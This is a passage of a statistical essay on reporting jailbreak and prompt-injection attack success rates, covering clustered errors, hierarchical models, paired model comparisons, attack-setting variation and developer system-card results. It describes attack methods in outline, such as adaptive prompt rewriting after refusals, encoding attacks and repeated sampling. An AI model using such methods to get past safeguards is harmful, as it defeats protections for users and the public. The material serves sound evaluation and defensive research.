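The tester still has to decide which requests belong to the same family. AdvBench looks very different at thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95, so it makes sense to calculate the standard error at several thresholds. Missing a real family makes the standard error too small, whereas grouping unrelated requests into a broad family hardly changes it, because ρ is near zero, as long as plenty of families remain.

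Keeping one request per family is simpler, but it changes the average as well as its error. The bomb request counts 24 times in the full AdvBench average but only once after removing duplicates, which is closer to what most readers would assume.

### When there are only a few families

Clustered standard errors and family resampling both estimate the variation between families from those in the test, so the test needs a reasonable number of families. Suppose a test has five all-or-nothing families and a true average of 20%. All five fail with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, in which case the tester would report 0% with a clustered standard error of zero. With 20 families and a true average of 5%, this would happen 36% of the time.

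When the prompts in each family either all succeed or all fail, the tester can use an exact binomial interval with families as the units. For four successes in 20 families, this interval is 6% to 44%, whereas the average plus or minus 1.96 clustered standard errors gives 2% to 38%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tests adding an artificial group to the data before resampling, so that intervals from small samples are less likely to collapse.

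No calculation helps if the test has only one template. Suppose the average success rate is 20%, and templates account for 10% of the variance, requests for 40%, and everything else for the remaining 50%. With T templates applied to R requests each, the variance of the average is

0.16 × [0.1/T + 0.4/R + 0.5/(T × R)].

Testing one template on 1,000 requests gives a standard error of 12.7 points, while testing ten templates on 100 requests gives 4.8 points with the same number of prompts. Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent would give 1.3 points in both cases. The data from the one-template test would not reveal the problem, because measuring variation between templates requires at least two.

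### Hierarchical models

Templates and families usually cut across each other, since each template meets many families and each family meets many templates. A hierarchical model can handle both by giving each its own effect:

ln(θ/(1 − θ)) = overall level + family effect + request effect + template effect.

The effects of each type come from a bell curve with a mean of zero, and the fit estimates the spread of each curve. The logarithm on the left, called the log-odds, keeps θ between 0 and 1. Estimating the spreads leads to partial pooling, where the estimate for a family with three draws is close to the average of all families, while the estimate for one with 300 draws is close to its own observed rate.

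*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian models of this type for AI evaluations, especially those with fewer than about 20 data points per group. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items right. The average over all items is 78% because there are about five times as many reasoning items. The hierarchical estimate is about two thirds, midway between the two domain scores. An average over AdvBench has the same problem, because its largest families of prompts get the most weight.

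A Bayesian model requires more assumptions, including a prior, which is a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior gives only a 5% chance to a spread between domains above 0.2 on the log-odds scale, yet the two domains came out 1.8 apart. Each domain had over a thousand items, so the prior had little effect on the estimates of the domains' own rates. But two domains are too few to estimate a spread, so the interval for the overall level still depends on the prior on the spread. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors to check that they are reasonable, and checking that the fitting algorithm has converged.

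*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared ways of handling grouped data on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates. On the agent benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, while the hierarchical model's estimate of how much extra reasoning helps was four times less sensitive. Some of that stability comes from pooling and priors, which keep estimates steady when data are scarce, whether or not the estimates are right.

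Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), written for the US standards institute NIST. A well-specified hierarchical model gave much the same averages as methods without a regression and estimated the uncertainty in those averages more efficiently. The model needs more assumptions, but analysts can check some of them against the data.

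For jailbreaks, the bell curve is the most worrying assumption. A family whose attacks always or never succeed has log-odds of plus or minus infinity, so a single bell curve across families will fit the filter results badly. The analyst would have to put the mixture inside the hierarchy, with whole families belonging to the "always" or "never" group, and would need many families to fit it.

### Comparing two models on the same requests

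Dependence can also make a comparison of two models more precise. If the same requests tend to succeed against both models, a test set that happens to contain many of them raises both attack success rates, and much of that chance variation cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

Hughes and colleagues measured this shared difficulty. For each model, they ranked the requests by how many draws the attack needed to break them, with all unbroken requests tied for last. The rank correlations between models were typically 0.6 to 0.8. A model with a defense called circuit breaking had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others, perhaps because it fails on different requests.

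Miller gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B on the same requests as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between their scores. Take two models with success rates spread as in model C, 100 requests, and a correlation of 0.7 between their θ values. (The correlations in Hughes and colleagues concern ranks, so 0.7 is only a rough stand-in.)

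| Standard error of the difference, in points | Different requests for each model | Same requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One draw per request | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Many draws per request | 4.0 | 2.2 |

With one draw per request, half of the variance comes from random variation between draws on the same request. This variation is independent across the two models, so the correlation between their verdicts is only 0.35. With many draws per request, the correlation between their success rates approaches 0.7, at which point a paired comparison needs only 30% as many requests as an unpaired one for the same precision. If the requests form families, the tester should first take the difference between the models on each request, then apply the clustered formula to those differences.

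Researchers don't always use paired tests when models face the same prompts. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) used an unpaired test to compare seven models, with 250 outcomes each, and found significant differences in 14 of 21 pairs. If all seven faced the same prompts, a paired test would have been more sensitive. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, about one of the 21 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance even if all the models were equally safe.

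Comparing the models' separate intervals ignores the pairing between their results on the same prompts. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent when one interval lies inside the other. That rule is unreliable because a very small test produces an interval wide enough to contain almost any other model's.

Newer evidence on shared difficulty comes from a much larger set of models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected one response at temperature 0 from each of up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted a model from educational testing, which *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses:

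probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b))).

Here s is the model's general level of safety, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. Each item has the same a and b for every model. Ten items chosen for each model predicted its full score on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. Choosing items this way could not help if the difficult requests were different for each model.

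The shared difficulty has limits, however. The items differed about tenfold in *a*, and no single scale of safety fitted all eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three scales. One of them, which they call contextual harm, is based on AdvBench and a health benchmark. Those are the only two benchmarks scored by text matching, so this scale may partly reflect how they were scored.

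The benchmarks also overlap. Models' safety levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so a good result on both is not much stronger evidence than a good result on one. Golchin and Wetter found that 25 of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a third set, came directly from AdvBench.

Shared difficulty helps when comparing models, but it makes an attack's average over many models a less reliable measure of the attack. Suppose a tester runs an attack on ten models with the same 100 requests and many draws on each. With a correlation of 0.7 between every pair of models, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so the ten models count as about 1.4 independent ones. The standard error of the average falls only from 2.8 points for one model to 2.4 for ten. Giving each model its own 100 requests would reduce it to 0.9.

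## How a red-team summary should be written

A tester needs to know when two success rates can be compared before deciding what a summary should contain. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing them.

### When two rates are comparable

A measured success rate estimates some underlying quantity, called the estimand, such as the chance that one draw on a certain kind of harmful request succeeds. Comparing two success rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that their estimands are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each test measures its own estimand accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients would not fix that.

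Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to make the estimand explicit by stating what counts as a success, what population the requests come from, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. Testers also have to say how they combine several draws on a request into one result, since ASR@1 and ASR@50 are different estimands.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on 160 requests. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time with one response each, and the best attack reached 88% with about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the unaltered requests 50 times each at temperature 2, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But repetition alone could explain most of the attack's apparent advantage over 31%, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend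 that anyone reporting a success rate over many attempts show that the attack beats plain repetition.

The requests themselves can make a success rate invalid. In the same set of 160, ten requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one of them would clearly break the rules, that complying with two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. A success rate above 80% in that category is therefore weak evidence about safety.

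A comparison between two models can also fail because of the judge, even when the same judge scores both. In one of their examples, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For the first model, the judge misses 10% of harmful responses and falsely flags 30% of harmless ones. For the second, it misses 24% and falsely flags 16%. The expected measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%. This is why they want error rates for each model and each attack rather than one overall accuracy.

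The two conditions don't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure. They also don't require anything about the spread of success rates, so models A and B from the worked example, which have the same 20% average, could meet both conditions and still look identical.

### Variation between attack settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the number of times an attacking model may revise its prompt, and papers often publish the success rate for only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

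VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

where the mean is over all the settings tested. It is 0 if every setting works equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

The study tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, running each request once per setting. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. PAIR had nine settings, which combined three sets of instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds. The other attack, which teaches the target model a code within the prompt, had 36 settings.

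| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean of settings | VSM | Union Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Code, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Code, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

VSM measures only variation between settings, and it depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. For example, PAIR with one round is a shortened version of PAIR with three. If only the three-round settings count, the mean on Mistral rises to 59% and the VSM falls from 0.43 to 0.14. For the other attack on Mistral, restricting one of its two parameters to its strongest value lowers the VSM from 0.80 to 0.19. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to list the settings they tested, which lets readers see what was included, but VSMs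 from papers with different lists are not comparable. A high VSM means that the attack needs tuning, but the model is no safer against someone who already knows the best setting.

Union Coverage mixes all three kinds of variation: between settings, between requests and between draws. Maple and colleagues attribute the gap between the best setting and the union to settings that work on different requests. Luck could produce the same gap, since each new setting is also a new draw. With one round on Mistral, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If their successes were independent of each other, the union would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%, and the measured union was 48%. Here are all six cases:

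| Union of the three sets of PAIR instructions | If independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, one round | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B, two rounds | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B, three rounds | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, one round | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, two rounds | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, three rounds | 96% | 93% |

The measured union is slightly lower than the union expected under independence every time, but it would be higher if the instructions mainly succeeded on different requests. Some specialisation is still possible, because requests that are easy under all three sets of instructions lower the union and could hide the effect. Comparing the union of three runs of the best setting with the union of three different settings would separate the two explanations.

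Maple and colleagues agree that a summary should report the best setting, because it shows what an attacker can do. They argue that this isn't enough, since an attacker can also switch between settings. The union measures that ability well, but it doesn't prove that the settings differ.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives prompt injection results at several budgets. One set of results comes from a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. Here, a scenario corresponds to a request and an attempt to a draw.

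| Chance of a successful attack within | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These budgets are too small to show much about the spread. For Opus 5, the formula for identical scenarios gives 3.9% and 5.8%, not far above the measured figures. Rounding in the 0.4% figure could explain much of the difference. The breakdown by type of task is more informative. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

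Anthropic describes a problem with the comparison to other companies' models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against prompt injection, but tested the others through public interfaces that may include such safeguards. Among those others, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Anthropic also added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, so the figures are not comparable with those in earlier cards.

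OpenAI publishes less detail. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. On its evaluations hub, OpenAI uses an automatic grader to check whether responses are "not unsafe", and tests jailbreaks with StrongREJECT and a second evaluation. The share of safe responses is one minus the average attack success rate, so it has the same limits. A mid-2026 press comparison found no Google results broken down by number of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework can estimate differences between groups of tasks, but outsiders can use it only if a developer releases results by group.

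The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) separates its results by type of attack. Nearly all the jailbreaks it confirmed on frontier models came from attacks that adapt to refusals, usually within one or two revisions. Fixed, prewritten attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. That difference is important, but a 0.2% rate would still mean about 100 successes per model, which could all involve the same request or 100 different ones.

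Sometimes a developer has results for each request but publishes only the average. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding prompts ten times each on Mythos 5.1 and reported a refusal rate of 90.3%, so the model failed to refuse about 59 of 610 attempts. It may have almost never refused six of the prompts, or it may have failed to refuse nearly every prompt once. Anthropic could tell these cases apart from its stored results without running anything new.

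The choice of headline also matters. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticizes that card for reporting safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The executive summary for Fable 5.1 calls it Anthropic's most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the card's coding section reports a test in which attacks succeeded more than three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 5.

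### Two budgets for one model

That coding test is the best real example of results at two attempt budgets. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same 40. Without safeguards against prompt injection, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (ASR@1), and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 77.5% (ASR@200).

If every scenario had a success rate θ of 9.26%, the chance that 200 independent attempts on a given scenario would all fail would be about four in a billion. This happened in nine scenarios, so either success rates must differ between scenarios or failures on the same scenario must be correlated.

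The two figures don't show how the 31 broken scenarios differ from each other. All 31 could have a θ of about 12%, or three could have a θ of 100% and the other 28 about 2.5%. Either case gives the published average, with about 31 scenarios broken in 200 attempts. Within ten attempts, however, about 22 scenarios would break in the first case and about 9 in the second. A Beta distribution chosen to match the two published figures gives 16, and no third figure exists to test it against. The success counts for the 40 scenarios, which Gray Swan must have, would show how the scenarios differ.

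Results can also vary with which model answers. When one of Anthropic's filters for cyberattacks or biology intervenes, an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1. In this test, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that got a valid response, with an attack success rate of 9.77%. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The average therefore describes the product a customer would use, but provides almost no information about the new model. The zero should also be interpreted cautiously, because those 369 requests may come from just a few scenarios that don't trigger the filter.

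A summary needs both the average and the coverage, as results from a second, stronger attacker show. On Opus 5 with extended thinking, the attacker succeeded on 90.9% of attempts. Probes that check incoming material for injected instructions cut this to 18.2%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. A reader would think the probes had removed four fifths of the problem from the average alone, or that they had done nothing from the scenario count alone. The probes slow attacks, which helps if something else stops the attacker before it makes many attempts.

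The kind of task where a model is weakest can also change. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the older Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment but succeeded in 57.1% of cases on a graphical interface, even with safeguards on. Fable 5.1 was weakest at coding, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 14 graphical scenarios. Both the attackers and the systems had changed between the two sets of results, so a breakdown by task from one card is a poor guide to the next.

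### A summary of 4,000 draws

Here is what a fuller summary could look like for an invented test of 200 requests with 20 draws each. The requests form 50 families of four closely related tasks. The histogram comes first:

| Successes in 20 draws | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 18 | 19 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 132 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |

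The rest fits in one table:

| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Attack | one attack at one setting, with new wording on every draw |
| Sampling | temperature 1, new random seed each time, extended reasoning on, no guard classifier, no fallback model |
| No success in 20 draws | 132 requests (66%), each with a θ that could be as high as 15% |
| Success on all 20 draws | 16 requests (8%), which make up four whole families, each request with a θ of at least 86% |
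| In between | 52 requests (26%), of which 50 succeeded one to six times and 2 succeeded 19 times |
| Average, ASR@1 | 12% (95% interval 4% to 20%, clustered by family) |
| ASR@5 | 21% (13% to 29%) |
| ASR@10 | 27% (20% to 35%) |
| ASR@20 | 34% (27% to 41%) |
| Judge's false alarms | about 0.7% of harmless responses |
| Judge's misses | about 7% of harmful responses (1% to 17%) |

The one-line version is "The attack success rate was 12%."

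The sampling row matters because Gray Swan had to correct this kind of detail. In earlier cards, runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed.

The figures in the judge's rows come from people reading responses. The judge flagged 506 responses. The readers checked all 148 flags on requests that had only a few, plus five flags from each of the 18 requests that had 19 or 20. They rejected 26 of the 148 and none of the others they checked. Eighteen requests had only false flags, so without the readers the summary would have listed 86 broken requests instead of 68. The readers also checked 300 randomly chosen unflagged responses and found three harmful ones, all on requests already known to break. That implies about 35 missed successes in the whole test, though the true number could easily be 7 or 100. The histogram uses the corrected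 flags and omits the estimated misses because nobody knows which requests they belong to.

The ASR@N figures don't need a fitted curve. If a request had k successes in 20 draws, the chance that N of those draws, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − (20 − k choose N) / (20 choose N).

For a request with two successes and N = 5, the formula gives 45%. Averaging over all 200 requests gives the ASR@5 row. The formula works for any N up to 20.

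The interval around the average uses the family as the unit. Treating all 200 requests as unrelated would give an interval of 8% to 16%, about half as wide. Most of the difference comes from the four families that always succeed, because another sample of 50 families might easily have contained two such families, or seven.

Group labels can overstate what 20 draws show, which is a fair objection to this style of reporting. The data don't support calling the 132 requests "safe", or labelling the 16 requests with 20 successes "always". "No success in 20 draws" is accurate, and the 15% limit next to it (14% from the draws, plus an allowance for the judge's misses) shows readers how weak the evidence is for any single request. The group in between has no natural boundaries, and its two requests with 19 successes are more like the 16 with 20 than like the other 50 in the group. Publishing the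 histogram lets readers choose different boundaries.

### When the histogram is enough

A fitted mixture would add nothing to this summary, because the histogram already shows the separate group at the top. Fitting one would only repeat this as an estimated share of 9% with a success rate near 1. If all requests had a θ of 12%, about 16 of the 200 would show no success in 20 draws and hardly any would show more than seven. In the histogram, 132 show no success and 18 show more than seven. Chance also can't explain the empty stretch from 7 to 18, because the count for a single request has a standard deviation of at most 2.2.

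A statistical model is useful when the histogram is too blurred to read, for example with only five draws per request, or when the number of draws varies between requests.

Forecasting beyond 20 draws requires a statistical model. Here, the forecast would depend mostly on the model's assumptions about the 132 unresolved requests, and the earlier example with an optional immune group showed how far such forecasts can diverge. If a developer needs ASR@100, the summary should give forecasts from at least two models that fit the counts, labelled as forecasts, or the tester should make more draws.

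### The decision that changes

Suppose the developer can add a limit of five attempts per user before release, and could also delay the release to retrain the model on particular subjects. A developer who has only the 12% average would naturally assume that all requests carry about the same risk. Twenty attempts would then break 92% of requests and five would break 47%, so the limit seems to protect almost half of them. With no obvious subjects to retrain on, the developer would probably release the model with the limit.

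The full summary shows that the limit lowers the share of broken requests from 34% to 21%, a much smaller gain than the 45 points one might expect from the average. The limit doesn't stop the 16 requests that succeed on the first attempt, which account for 320 of the 480 successes. These requests belong to only four families, so they are a manageable target. Retraining that fixed those four families and changed nothing else would cut the average from 12% to 4%. Combined with the limit, it would leave 13% of requests broken.

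By number of requests alone, the limit still prevents answers to more requests than the retraining does, 26 against 16. The reason to delay the release is that a casual user with no skill or persistence can get the 16 answers that retraining would prevent. If the four families concern something minor and the worst subjects are in the middle group, the developer might reasonably release with the limit. A severity rating for each group would help the developer decide. Either way, the retrained model needs to be tested with new wordings, since training may fix only the tested prompts.

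### Rankings and expected harm

People choosing between models want a single number to rank them by, which a histogram doesn't provide. The summary should give one number suited to its purpose and state the attempt budget, such as ASR@1 for a service where attackers get one chance or ASR@20 for one where they can retry freely. The tester should choose the budget before seeing the results, since rankings can reverse as the budget grows.

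A ranking can reflect nothing but chance. In Anthropic's tests with a graphical interface, Fable 5.1 had two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, in two different scenarios. Opus 5 had five, all in one scenario. Which model ranks first therefore depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted, and Anthropic correctly treats the difference as noise. In the coding test, the first attacker succeeded in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 27 against Opus 5. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if every scenario that broke for Opus 5 also broke for Fable 5.1, and even then McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. A ranking table should show such pairs as tied.

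A better defense of the average is that it measures expected harm. If a million people each make one harmful request, the expected number of successes is a million times ASR@1, whether the successes come from a few requests or are spread over all of them. AI4I similarly notes that with millions of interactions a day, even a small success rate produces a steady stream of harmful outputs.

The argument assumes, though, that real users make the same requests as the test set, in the same proportions, and don't retry after a refusal. It also assumes that every success does about the same amount of harm, or that the average weights successes by severity.

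The first assumption matters most when a few requests always succeed. In the invented test, the four weak families make up 8% of the requests. The average would be about 5% if they made up 1% of real misuse, and about 33% if they made up 30%. With the results by family, a reader can recalculate the average for the mix of requests a service actually receives, which isn't possible from the published 12% alone.

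### Paying for draws and protecting weak requests

Drawing 20 responses per request costs 20 times as much as drawing one. A tester who cares only about ASR@1 should spend the money on more families instead of repeated draws. For other testers, two draws per request are enough to show whether requests differ, and further draws can go where they matter for the forecast.

Often, though, the extra draws already exist. Gray Swan's attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario, and Anthropic ran each malicious coding prompt ten times. Maple and colleagues make the same point about attack papers, where finding the best setting usually means trying several. Publishing the counts takes very little work by comparison. Storing them matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

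A summary can include the histogram and the number of families without identifying any request. The developer should keep the list of the 16 requests that always succeed private until the problem is fixed, because it would greatly help attackers. The histogram does show that easy targets exist, which could encourage someone to look for them, but an attacker can discover the same thing by trying each subject once.

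For the most dangerous subjects, even a breakdown by category may reveal too much. A developer can then publish the histogram for the whole test with a statement about severity, and give the categories only to outside auditors. Anthropic made a similar statement about its browser tests, where 29 attacks succeeded across 10 of 110 scenarios. It did not name the scenarios, but reported that staff had checked every successful attack by hand and that all were in low-severity scenarios.
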